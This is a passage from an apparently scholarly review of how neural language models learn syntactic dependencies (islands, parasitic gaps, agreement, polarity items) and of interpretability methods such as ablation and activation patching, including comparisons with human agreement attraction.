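These results matter to linguists because of an old argument, the poverty of the stimulus. According to this argument, children know rules that they could not have learned from the language they hear alone, so they must be born with some bias towards them. Islands are a standard example. Nobody tells children which questions are impossible, and the sentences they hear would also fit a grammar without islands.

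Wilcox, Futrell and Levy reply that their networks have no built-in bias towards human grammar and learned many of the islands anyway. They estimate that children hear about 11 million words a year, so the Wikipedia LSTM was trained on about eight years' worth. They think this refutes the argument as it applies to the islands the networks learned, but not to every fact about islands.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that models do well on simple sentences. They test two constructions in which a second gap rescues a gap inside an island:

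- *Parasitic gaps.* "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical, because the gap after "to" is inside the subject. Removing "you" creates a second gap, after "annoy", and makes the sentence acceptable.
- *Across-the-board movement.* "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical, because only one half of the pair has a gap. Removing "you" fixes this sentence too.

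They generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for the other construction, and tested seven models. These ranged from two networks trained on 8.6 million words of child-directed speech to GPT-3 and GPT-J, which were trained on more text than a person would hear in thousands of years.

In their first test, a model succeeds if it finds "soon" more likely than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 did so in 40.9 percent of the parasitic gap sentences and 71.6 percent of the others. No other model got above 18.1 and 30.1 percent. But this test compares two different words, and "you" is far more common after "annoy" than "soon". Lan and colleagues recognise the problem, so their second test asks whether the preference for "soon" is stronger with a filler than without one:

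(S(B) − S(D)) − (S(A) − S(C)) > 0

Here A to D are the four versions of the new sentences, arranged as in the table about the lion. This is the 2018 interaction with its terms rearranged, except that Lan and colleagues count how often it is positive instead of averaging its size. GPT-3 and GPT-j now did well, GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent, and the models trained on less text did considerably worse.

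A model might fail because its training text lacks the evidence or because it learns poorly. To find out which, Lan and colleagues retrained a transformer on English Wikipedia plus 200 extra sentences that were simpler in structure than the test sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Construction | Test | Wikipedia only | With extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | "soon" more likely than "you" | 1.3 | 5.3 |
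| Parasitic gaps | preference stronger with a filler | 14.4 | 65.5 |
| Across the board | "soon" more likely than "you" | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across the board | preference stronger with a filler | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The transformer could clearly use the evidence once it had some. Lan and colleagues take this as tentative support for the view that ordinary text contains too little of it, and that children must rely partly on something innate. They trained with a single set of random starting values, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia may contain other evidence that a better learner could use.

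The transformer scored 14.4 percent, although a model that had learned nothing about parasitic gaps should score about 50. This may be partly because the transformer, like the LSTMs of 2018, had learned that one filler goes with one gap. In "who John's talking to", the filler already goes with the gap after "to", so the model would not predict another gap. That rule is right almost everywhere else. It could explain a score near 50 percent, but not one this far below it, so something else must also be lowering the score, perhaps the odd sequence "talking to is going to".

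### Replies and child-sized text

Futrell, one of the three authors whom Lan and colleagues criticise, replied in the 2026 lecture that some theories of grammar explain parasitic gaps with machinery beyond the ordinary link between filler and gap, so a model could lack that machinery and still have learned the link and its islands. He also argued that the results are not obviously failures, because psychologists would take the same results in people's reading times as evidence that the readers had the dependency.

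The first reply is a persuasive defence of the 2024 study's claims about particular islands. It does less to show that a neutral learner could acquire everything adults know about question words, which Lan and colleagues doubt. The second reply fits the larger models but not the Wikipedia transformer, which had the wrong preference in 86 percent of the parasitic gap sentences.

*Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post on a reading group's blog, sympathises with Lan and colleagues' aim but questions how they interpret the model results, including their use of models as stand-ins for a good general learner.

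Larger models have less trouble with parasitic gaps. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) found GPT-4's judgments of them nearly perfect in English and good in Norwegian. A model can therefore learn the construction from text, but GPT-4 was trained on far more language than any child hears, so the finding does not change the argument about children.

That argument depends on the amount of text, and eight years' worth may be too much. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), children respect some islands by the age of three. At 11 million words a year, a three-year-old has heard about 33 million words, roughly a third of what the Wikipedia LSTM learned from.

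The same paper describes experiments by Chang and colleagues (2025) on models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM, a collection of text meant to match the amount of language a child experiences. These models failed to learn that "whether" clauses and adverbial clauses are islands. The Wikipedia LSTM passed on both with 90 million words, but Chang and colleagues used a stricter standard. Nobody can yet say how much of the difference comes from the standard and how much from the text. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also examines a model of BabyLM size, but tests only the link itself, not islands.

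### One rule or several?

Questions are not the only sentences with fillers and gaps. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, compare four constructions:

- *Embedded questions:* I know what Mary bought today
- *Clefts:* It is these snacks that Mary bought today
- *"Tough" sentences:* These snacks are tough to buy here
- *Topicalisation:* These snacks, Mary bought today

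These constructions look different, but each has a gap after the verb, and the same island constraints apply to all of them. Linguists therefore think that speakers use one rule for the whole group. If a network does too, training it further on one construction should improve its performance on the others.

Howitt and colleagues began with the Wikipedia LSTM, which linked filler and gap in the first three constructions but not in topicalisation. They retrained it from scratch on the same text plus 864 cleft sentences, half with a gap and half without. None of the clefts contained an island.

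The extra clefts did not significantly change the network's results on simple sentences in any construction, and the network still failed on topicalisation. It got better at islands in clefts, and in questions the filler no longer measurably affected a gap inside an island. It got worse at islands in "tough" sentences, where it now linked the filler to a gap inside an island as strongly as to one outside.

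Howitt and colleagues then added 864 topicalised sentences instead. The network learned that a fronted phrase makes a gap less surprising, but not that it makes an object more surprising. "The cheese" was less surprising to the network in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week", when it should have been more surprising.

They conclude that the network learns each construction separately from its surface form. The damage to "tough" sentences is good evidence for this, since a network with one shared rule about islands should have improved on those sentences too. The results on simple sentences are weaker evidence, because the network already handled questions, clefts and "tough" sentences. Only topicalisation had room to improve, and the network couldn't fully learn it even from direct examples, so training on clefts was unlikely to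 help much. The result also comes from one small LSTM, although GPT-2 showed a similar pattern before any extra training. Behavioural tests may not be enough to settle the question, and researchers have also looked inside transformers for attention heads that several of these constructions share.

Howitt and colleagues also found a flaw in how the 2024 study measures islands. Its main test combines sentences with and without gaps into one statistic. For clefts, that statistic indicated that the original LSTM had learned about islands. When they analysed the two kinds of sentence separately, the network passed only on those with a gap. Without a gap, it assigned higher surprisal to the grammatical version than to the ungrammatical one. Some of the 28 passes in the larger study could hide a similar failure, so the safer figure to quote is the 42 out of 64 on the stricter criterion, which keeps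 the two kinds apart.

### Pronouns and the links that grammar forbids

An island is a part of a sentence where grammar forbids a link that would otherwise be possible. Grammar restricts pronouns in a similar way. A reflexive such as "himself" normally has to refer to the subject of its own clause. In "The baron said the actress hurt herself", changing "herself" to "himself" would be wrong, even if the baron was the one hurt, because "the baron" is not the subject of "hurt".

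An ordinary pronoun can't refer to a name inside its own scope, a rule linguists call Principle C. In "When she was tired, Mary went home", "she" can be Mary, but in "She said that Mary was tired", it can't be, because "Mary" is in the scope of "she" (in technical terms, "she" c-commands "Mary").

The controls with "the actress" and "his" or "her" show that LSTMs and transformers connect pronouns with earlier nouns of the same gender. This is only a preference, since "her" could refer to someone else. Reflexives are a stricter test. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM chose correctly between forms like "himself" and "themselves" in 83 percent of simple sentences, but in only 55 percent of sentences where a relative clause with another noun separated the subject from the reflexive. Chance is 50 percent.

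That LSTM was not well trained, as its results on polarity items showed, so its score probably understates what LSTMs can do. But poor training may not fully explain the low score, since most of the networks Hu and colleagues trained also had trouble with licensing.

Principle C is harder to test, because "She said that Mary was tired" is a good sentence as long as "she" and "Mary" are different people. One test uses the gender of the name. After "When she was tired", a reader tends to expect a woman's name, so "John" is surprising. After "She said that", the next name has to refer to someone else, so its gender should matter much less. In *Do LSTMs Know about Principle C?*, Jeff Mitchell and colleagues (2019) tested an LSTM on sentences from two published experiments with people. The LSTM was not sensitive to Principle C, although the people had been.

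This failure is easier to understand than the ones with islands. Gaps inside islands hardly ever occur in text, so a network can learn not to predict them. Sentences like the one about Mary occur all the time, and nothing in the words shows who "she" is. The text contains only indirect evidence of the rule, in how often a pronoun and a later name happen to agree in gender.

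## What inside the network carries these dependencies?

Howitt and colleagues concluded from an LSTM's predictions that it had learned questions, clefts and topicalised sentences separately, but predictions alone rarely settle this. Suppose a model correctly predicts the gap in both "I know what Mary bought today" and "It is these snacks that Mary bought today". One part of the network may respond to any fronted phrase that still needs a gap, or one part may respond to "know what" and another to "it is". Both designs give the same answers on a test, but damaging one part would affect them differently, so researchers have begun to intervene in the networks.

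### Why a readable feature may go unused

Classifiers can read scope, case and grammaticality from a network's internal states, but each classifier is itself trained, so its accuracy may partly reflect its own learning. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the problems with this method. A complex classifier can memorise the labels of individual words, so it may do well even when those labels are random. A network can also retain a feature it doesn't need. In one experiment Belinkov describes, a classifier could read a feature from the networks' states even though the feature had the same value in every example of their task and so could not help them learn it.

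*Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022) used classifiers to read grammatical gender and number from the vectors of nouns. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the original sentences but less accurate on altered versions, apparently because they relied in part on accidental features of the original text.

A network can't use information that its state doesn't contain, so a feature has to be readable from the state before it can affect the output. But Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, stress that a readable feature isn't necessarily used. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore treats a classifier's result as an upper bound on what the model could use. For example, when the network in Ravfogel and colleagues' Basque study chose the wrong ending, their classifiers could often still read the right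 case from its state, which leaves open whether that information ever affected the endings the network chose.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off part of a network, usually by setting its values to zero, to see which behaviour suffers. If a model prefers "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" but prefers "is" once a certain unit is off, that unit contributed to the choice. However, the unit may hardly ever take the value zero, so setting it to zero can itself disrupt the rest of the network. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of switching off random units.

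Activation patching replaces a value inside the network with the corresponding value from another sentence. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and saves the output of one attention head at the last word. The researcher then runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", inserts the saved output at the same point and lets the run continue. Suppose "are" was originally four times as probable as "is". If "is" becomes more probable than "are", the head carries the subject's number. If the ratio stays at four, either the head doesn't carry the subject's number or other parts of the network compensate.

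The two sentences differ only in "key" and "keys", so any difference between the two outputs comes from that word. Patching should also produce a specific change, from "are" to "is", while ablation may just make the model worse.

### How one LSTM carries number

The first detailed studies examined the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues trained. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to predict, from the LSTM's state after each word, whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The classifiers trained on the second layer's memory averaged 91 percent accuracy on sentences where the LSTM preferred the right verb and 65 percent on sentences where it preferred the wrong one.

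In sentences the LSTM got wrong, a classifier was less accurate at reading number from the network's state even at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. After the attractor, the classifier's accuracy fell below chance. The state probably contained the attractor's number at that point, because a two-option classifier that scores below chance is systematically choosing the wrong number. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude instead that the state no longer contained the number information.

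They then stopped the LSTM just after the subject and adjusted its state slightly, so that the classifiers' prediction moved towards the correct number. When the LSTM read the rest of the sentence, its accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' English test rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. On the nonsense versions it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent. (The starting figures are about three points below the published ones, for reasons the researchers could not find.)

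The first gain amounts to only three of the test's 41 original sentences, so it is less impressive than it looks. The second amounts to 18 of 369. The adjustment also requires knowing the right answer, so it can't improve the model on new text. But it shows that the information the classifiers detect at the subject influences a verb several words later.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, switched off each of the same LSTM's 1,300 units in turn. They found that two, units 776 and 988, had an exceptional effect on accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

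| Example | Whole network | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. When the sentence contains an attractor, removing the relevant unit lowers the LSTM's agreement accuracy to chance. Removing the plural unit also lowers accuracy when both nouns are plural, but removing the singular unit doesn't when both are singular. This fits the finding from contextual decomposition that the same LSTM treats singular as the default, although the singular unit did matter in one type of sentence without an attractor.

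Between the subject and the verb, both units keep the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, which is the simplest way for an LSTM to preserve the subject's number.

To find what controls the timing of these gates, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity reflects how many phrases are still open at each word. One of them, unit 1150, stays active from the subject to its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them, and its activity drops immediately afterwards. Its connections to the two number units are among the strongest they receive. These connections push the forget gates open and the input gates shut, so the number units keep the grammatical number they have stored while unit 1150 is active.

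The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units, because it rests on the unit's activity and connections. Switching off the whole group of syntax units lowered accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun. But when the researchers switched off one unit at a time, only 776 and 988 had a marked effect on accuracy, so other units probably help to control the gates.

Ten other units encode the number of the most recent noun, which helps with easy sentences but favors the wrong verb when there is an attractor. The two long-range units nearly always held the right number, even when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, and Lakretz and colleagues suspect that the short-range units outweighed them. Giulianelli and colleagues instead trace many errors to the subject. Their classifiers read the whole state at once, so they could easily have missed the correct value in two of the layer's 650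 units. Either way, the LSTM combines a structure-sensitive mechanism with a cruder one, which would explain why it usually handles attractors but makes more errors as they accumulate.

### Heads that attend to the subject

A transformer has no memory cells, but in some of its attention heads a verb attends mostly to its subject. These heads seem like the obvious mechanism for agreement and for identifying what the sentence is about. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four such heads in the smallest GPT-2.

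Their 48 sentences had beginnings like "The woman by the window is", where "amused" suits the woman and "dusty" suits the window. They forced all four heads to attend only to "window" and measured

subject preference = (P(full sentence) − P("The window is")) ÷ (P("The woman is") − P("The window is"))

Here P is the probability of "amused" divided by the combined probability of the two words. A value of 1 means the model continues the sentence as if only the woman had been mentioned, and 0 means it continues as if only the window had been.

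The average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the four heads had some influence, but the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. On this measure, their effect was not reliably larger than that of four random heads, which had a larger effect in 12.3 percent of simulations. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5 percent.

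Timkey and Linzen suggest that the information is also available elsewhere in the network, or that the heads mattered earlier in training but no longer do. Results from BERT favour the first explanation. Agreement accuracy fell by about 10 percent when Lasri and colleagues stopped the verb's position from attending to the subject, and by up to about 40 percent when they stopped every word from doing so. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words, and redirecting a few heads at the verb would not remove it.

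Lasri and colleagues also erased number from BERT's vectors by repeatedly removing the directions a classifier could use to detect it. This harmed agreement only when the directions came from the same kind of word they were removed from. Removing the verbs' number directions from a noun had no effect, nor did removing the nouns' directions from the verb's position. So BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs, even within one kind of agreement.

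### Units that several kinds of agreement share

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) studied the question on a larger scale in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, using all 67 BLiMP datasets and seven open transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit here is one number in the vector that a layer passes on. The version of Gemma 3 they used has 34 layers with 2,560 units each, or about 87,000 in total.

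For each dataset, the researchers recorded the absolute value of every unit's activity at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then selected the 1 percent of units whose values differed most between the two types of sentence, about 870 units in Gemma. When they split a dataset in half and selected units from each half separately, between 63 and 95 percent of the units were the same, compared with the 1 percent expected from random selection.

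They next set the selected units to zero and tested each model on sentence pairs they had not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 when they zeroed random units. The drop varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76, so the method did not find units on which DeepSeek's choice between the sentences depends.

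The difference between selected and random units is also less certain than those averages suggest. Setting the top 5 percent of units to zero caused a loss of 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for random units. Setting units to their average value instead reduced the losses to 7.88 and 5.82 points. Part of the extra loss from zeroing probably comes from GPT-2, whose units often have average values different from zero, unlike those of most of the other models.

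The next table shows how far two datasets select the same units, in percent, averaged over pairs of datasets and over the models.

| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("this book", "these books") | 68.9 | 10.1 |
| Subject and verb | 40.3 | 9.5 |
| Reflexive pronoun and its noun | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| Filler and gap | 13.2 | 5.2 |
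| Polarity items | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Islands | 4.9 | 2.3 |

The determiner figure is high partly because those datasets are so similar. The pair with the greatest overlap, 86 percent, differs only in whether the determiner or the noun changes. The overlap between the three kinds of agreement is more informative. It ranges from 15 to 23 percent, compared with 6 to 8 percent between agreement and everything else. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models.

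One of their controls weakens that conclusion. They replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3 percent, slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammar. Agreement pairs also usually differ in one noun, verb or pronoun, so some of the shared units may respond to a changed word rather than to agreement.

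Shared units show that the same places in a network respond to several kinds of error, but not that those places play the same role for each or that the model needs them for all. Each ablation switched off the units for one dataset and tested the model on that same dataset. None switched off only the units that subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement share to see whether both fail. Little overlap doesn't prove separate mechanisms either, because a network can store a feature as a pattern across many units, none of which reaches the top 1 percent.

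The study also compares languages, using Gemma and the subject–verb pairs from MultiBLiMP. Czech and Serbo-Croatian share 72 percent of their selected units, while Tamil and Breton share none. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, those with more similar syntax tend to have more overlap in their selected units (rank correlation 0.46). Closely related languages also share words and endings, which may explain some of this correlation.

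### One mechanism for fillers and gaps

Interventions at the gap itself suggest that models share structure across filler-gap constructions, although the 13 percent overlap for fillers and gaps seems to suggest that they treat each construction separately. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses, clefts and topicalised sentences, in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

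Their method is a selective form of patching. After "I know that the man liked", a model expects an object such as "him". After "I know who the man liked", the sentence can end. The researchers look for a direction **a**, of length 1, that carries this difference between the state **b** in the first sentence and the state **s** in the second:

new **b** = **b** + (**s**·**a** − **b**·**a**) **a**

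This gives **b** the second sentence's value along **a** and leaves the rest of **b** unchanged. Training adjusts **a**, but not the model, until the change makes the model predict the end of the sentence.

The researchers trained the direction on six constructions and tested it on the seventh. It usually worked there too, and far better than on two controls: subject–verb agreement, and verbs with and without objects, where the model chooses between the same endings but there is no filler. The direction therefore does more than make a full stop likely.

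The shared mechanism is less general than a grammatical rule. Transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, although the syntax stayed the same. Directions from single-clause sentences also lost much of their effect at the first verb of a two-clause sentence and recovered only near the gap. Directions tended to transfer from frequent constructions to rarer ones. Relative clauses were an exception, because their directions transferred poorly even though they are the most frequent of the seven constructions.

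*Filling in the Mechanisms* applied the same method to questions and topicalised sentences in a GPT-2 model trained on about 100 million words. It also found signs of a shared mechanism, but the mechanism depended on the particular words and took far more text to develop than children need. Howitt and colleagues' LSTM was trained on a similar amount of text, so their negative result may be due to the type of network or their behavioural test, and not only to a lack of data.

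A trained direction can pick up peculiarities of its training sentences. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka found that such directions failed on sentences with new words and a new template, so they relied on ordinary activation patching, which needs no training and gave similar results on both sets of sentences. They used the same seven constructions and measured how far each patch shifted the odds between, for example, the full stop and "her".

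In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9 stood out at the final verb. The same attention heads mattered for all seven constructions and for 20 questions from real text. They seem to move information about the filler to the verb, where later layers turn it into a prediction. To check that the heads don't just move any information over such a distance, Kumon and Yanaka also patched sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", with "Rome" and "Italy" as the alternative, and found a clearly different pattern. In larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models, the constructions also shared a mechanism.

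Saved versions of Pythia show how this mechanism develops during training. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as sentences like "Who the man liked was ...", and scores for embedded questions were close to their final values by step 4,000. Scores for the rarer construction were still below their final values at step 10,000, but the model ended up using the same heads for both. This supports the idea that models learn a mechanism from frequent constructions and later reuse it for rare ones.

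The low overlap of units need not conflict with this. Kryvosheieva and colleagues recorded activity at the end of the sentence, where it may already reflect an error, while patching tests the point where the model predicts the gap. An attention head can also write to many units.

### No single route for polarity items

Kumon and Yanaka applied the same patching to eight contexts for "any" and "ever", again in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. They changed the measure so that it follows only the polarity item, because a context can license "any" without making "some" less likely:

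score = log { [P(any | No) ÷ P(any | The)] × [P′(any | The) ÷ P′(any | No)] }

"No" and "The" stand for the sentences "No student has liked" and "The student has liked", and P′ is the probability after the two sentences have exchanged the output of one component. In an invented example, the probability is 0.08 after "No" and 0.01 after "The". If the exchange changes neither probability, the product is 8 × 1/8 = 1 and the score is 0. If the component accounts for the whole effect, the exchange swaps the two probabilities, so the product is 8 × 8 = 64 and the score is about 4.2.

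This time the pattern differed between contexts. With "no", the information reached the last word in earlier layers. Conditionals and superlatives relied on different components at that word. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the contexts share no single mechanism, and suggest that licensing depends on combinations of meaning and syntax that vary by context. The low overlap between polarity datasets in the study by Kryvosheieva and colleagues is consistent with this.

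Some of the variation may come from the test sentences. The filler–gap sentences all end in a short clause like "the teacher liked", while the polarity sentences place the licensor in different structures, from "Has the actor sold" to "This is the fastest kid that had liked". These differences could change the route through the network even if the model performs the same operation.

Kumon and Yanaka present their patching results as evidence against the claim of Jumelet and colleagues that language models assess polarity items through one property, downward entailment. The two findings are easier to reconcile than this suggests, partly because one comes from a transformer and the other from LSTMs. Jumelet and colleagues also applied their classifier to the LSTM's state just before the polarity item, after the network had processed the licensor. Different parts of a network could recognise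 "no", "if" and "the fastest" and still produce a similar signal by then. Tang's ablations also suggest a common signal, since removing one direction weakened the effect of several English licensing contexts in most models. The patching results therefore count against a single pathway from licensor to polarity item, but they don't rule out several pathways producing the same signal.

The filler–gap heads also matter for polarity items. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the output of those three heads by up to 1.5, accuracy improved or stayed the same on BLiMP's filler–gap tests and rose noticeably on polarity items, islands and reflexive pronouns. On subject–verb agreement, accuracy improved only for sentences with an attractor. These heads may help the model connect distant words in general.

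## Do models go wrong where people do?

People sometimes break grammar rules they know. English speakers, for example, may say or write "The key to the cabinets are missing", although they know that "key" takes "is". A model that prefers "are" in this sentence may also have learned the rule and failed to apply it, so one error is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the rule. The pattern of errors is more informative. If a model makes errors on the same sentences as people and gets the rest right, it may process sentences in a similar way. Errors on sentences that people find easy probably have another cause.

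### Agreement attraction in people

Psychologists use the term *agreement attraction* for the error with the key, because the nearby plural seems to attract the verb. Xiang, Grove and Giannakidou (2013), in *Dependency-dependent interference*, measured it in 88 English speakers. The participants read each sentence word by word at their own pace and then judged whether it was acceptable.

| Beginning of the sentence | Accepted | Reading time at the critical word |
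|---|---|---|
| The receptionist who the boss depends on never fails | 92% | 463 ms |
| The receptionist who the bosses depend on never fail | 28% | 509 ms |
| The receptionist who the boss depends on never fail | 12% | 547 ms |

The last two sentences break the same rule, but readers accepted the one with the plural "bosses" more than twice as often. The plural verb "depend" in that sentence may also have contributed. Readers still rejected it 72 percent of the time, so attraction only occasionally leads people to break a rule they otherwise follow.

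Researchers usually attribute this to faulty memory retrieval. When readers reach "fail", they search their memory for a plural subject. Nothing matches perfectly, but "bosses" is plural and is the subject of its own clause, so they sometimes retrieve it. *Predictability of the Retrieval Site Does Not Modulate Interference* (2025) describes similar interference in other dependencies, including the link between a gap and its filler.

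People also make this kind of error with gender. Turk and Neu cite experiments by Lacina and colleagues (2025) on gender agreement in Czech and Slovak, in which only nouns with an ambiguous case form caused attraction.

Sukumaran and colleagues report that their French LSTM differed from people on gender agreement. It made more errors on short phrases that contained an attractor, while people make more errors on longer phrases, which are harder to keep in memory. This contrast is tentative because the claim about people rests on a single earlier study, by Alonso and colleagues (2021), and Sukumaran and colleagues did not test French speakers on the LSTM's sentences.

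The test sentences may also explain the LSTM's side of the contrast. In the published examples, the extra words follow the attractor ("sac" in "la robe avec le sac que j'aime beaucoup est bleue"), so the attractor is closest to the adjective in the shortest sentences. A network that gives some weight to recent nouns would make most of its errors there.

### Eleven transformers and the readers' full pattern

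In a 2009 study by Wagers and colleagues, a noun that differed in number from the subject made people read an ungrammatical verb faster, but only when the subject was singular. This attraction effect did not appear in grammatical sentences. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested whether surprisal in eleven transformers with up to 4 billion parameters shows the same pattern.

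The first test used sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed". All eleven models showed attraction here. Compared with the singular "poster", the plural lowered the surprisal of "were" by an average of 2.4 bits. But "were" was still about 5 bits more surprising than the correct "was", or roughly 30 times less probable. A model can show attraction and still choose the right verb nearly every time, so a test that only counts errors would miss the effect.

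Even in these sentences, the models did not match people perfectly. Nine of them also showed attraction when the subject was plural and the verb was wrongly singular, but the readers did not.

In the second set of sentences, the attractor came before the subject, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote", where "want" should agree with "officer". Readers showed the same selective pattern as before. Eight of the models also showed attraction, but ten had an effect that theories of attraction cannot explain. They gave the correct verb "want" a higher probability in "The marine who the officers want" than in "The marines who the officers want", although a singular attractor should, if anything, make a plural verb less probable.

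No model reproduced the readers' full pattern, and the models differed widely from one another. Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement. The two Gemma models, one of which was the largest in the study, were among the least like people, though much larger models might do better.

### A prediction from a network, tested on people

Researchers can also use a network to suggest where people should have trouble. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) studied 20 Italian LSTMs, one from Gulordava and colleagues and 19 that they trained themselves the same way. As in English, very few units carried number over a distance. Switching off two of the 1,300 units lowered average accuracy to chance when the subject was plural and the attractor singular.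 For gender, switching off three had nearly the same effect.

So few units should be able to store only one subject's number at a time. The researchers tested this with sentences that have one subject and verb inside another:

- *Short:* "Il figlio che il ragazzo osserva evita" ("The son that the boy observes avoids")
- *Long:* "Il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita" ("The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids")

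In both sentences, the long-range units hold the number of "figlio" until the last verb. Units that track only the most recent noun can handle "ragazzo osserva" in the short sentence, but in the long one, "padri" overwrites the number of "ragazza" in these units before the verb "ama" arrives. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the inner verb would be harder than the outer one, although the outer verb is further from its subject, and that the inner verb would be much harder in the long sentences.

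They tested the predictions on 61 Italian-speaking students, who watched sentences appear one word at a time and reported violations. Each student saw 540 sentences, a third of which had a verb with the wrong number.

| Comparison | LSTM | Italian speakers |
|---|---|---|
| One subject and verb after another, not nested | almost no errors | few errors |
| Nested subjects that differ in number | more errors | more errors |
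| Inner verb compared with outer verb | inner verb harder | inner verb harder |
| Long inner dependency compared with short | far more errors | no significant extra effect |
| Inner verb, long sentences, subjects that differ | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

The match between the network and people on the inner verb is impressive, because the researchers derived the prediction from the network before testing people. But it does not show that people have similar units. Lakretz and colleagues point out that an existing theory of memory retrieval also predicts longer processing times on the inner verb.

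The main difference is in the long sentences, where the LSTM usually gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. People did only just better than chance there (p = 0.028). The two scores also measure different things, because the LSTM chose between two verb forms, while people made an error when they failed to report a violation. A reader who tends to answer "correct" when unsure will miss many violations, so 50 percent is not a clear chance level for people.

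The students also had an advantage, because they practised on 40 sentences per session and were told after each answer whether it was right. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, Lampinen later found that people perform near chance the first few times they meet difficult nested sentences, even after training. Practice with the task may therefore explain part of the gap between people and the LSTM.

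Transformers have the same weakness. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 in English. The models did very well on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are". When the researchers added a phrase such as "near the cabinets" after "man", all four models did worse than chance on "holds", but only when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The researchers did not test English speakers, so the title's comparison with humans relies on the Italian experiment.

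This result makes the LSTM's limited storage a less convincing explanation, since GPT-2 has direct access to "man" and doesn't rely on a small set of memory cells. In the sentences GPT-2 got wrong, both the first noun and the nearest noun were plural. A model that combined the grammatical number of all three nouns, without identifying the subject, would make the same mistake.

### Attraction as a stage in training

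Michaelov and Arnett followed Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten runs for each size. The models relied first on word frequency and then on the nearest noun, which shows how attraction can develop. The table shows what a model would choose if it relied entirely on one of these shortcuts.

| Sentence | More frequent form ("is") | Form that matches the last noun |
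|---|---|---|
| The athlete near the bike is | right | right |
| The athlete near the bikes is | right | wrong |
| The athletes near the bike are | wrong | wrong |
| The athletes near the bikes are | wrong | right |

Each shortcut gets two of the four sentences right, so a model could switch from one to the other while its average stayed at 50 percent. The change would show only in the separate scores. In the real models, the switch happened between about steps 128 and 512.

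Other verbs, such as "admire", are more frequent in the plural than in the singular, so they followed the same course with singular and plural reversed. The switch came later for verbs whose singular form the models split into two pieces. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that models learn the frequencies of single pieces first, then of pairs and then of longer sequences. This would explain the delay, because a model needs a sequence of three pieces (the noun and both pieces of the verb) to predict the "s" of a split verb from the noun before it.

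These findings offer an explanation of attraction that does not involve memory limits. "Bikes are" is a common sequence in correct English, so a model that has learned such pairs will tend to predict "are" after "the athlete near the bikes". The self-described exploratory study covers only English sentences with a prepositional phrase. It does not establish whether the models strictly count sequences at this stage or have a more general ability to use a growing amount of context.

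The shortcut of agreeing with the noun just before the verb cannot be the only source of attraction in fully trained models. In "The marines who the officer want to promote", that noun is "officer", the correct subject, but "marines" still influenced eight of von der Malsburg and Padó's eleven models.

### Do ambiguous case forms mislead models too?

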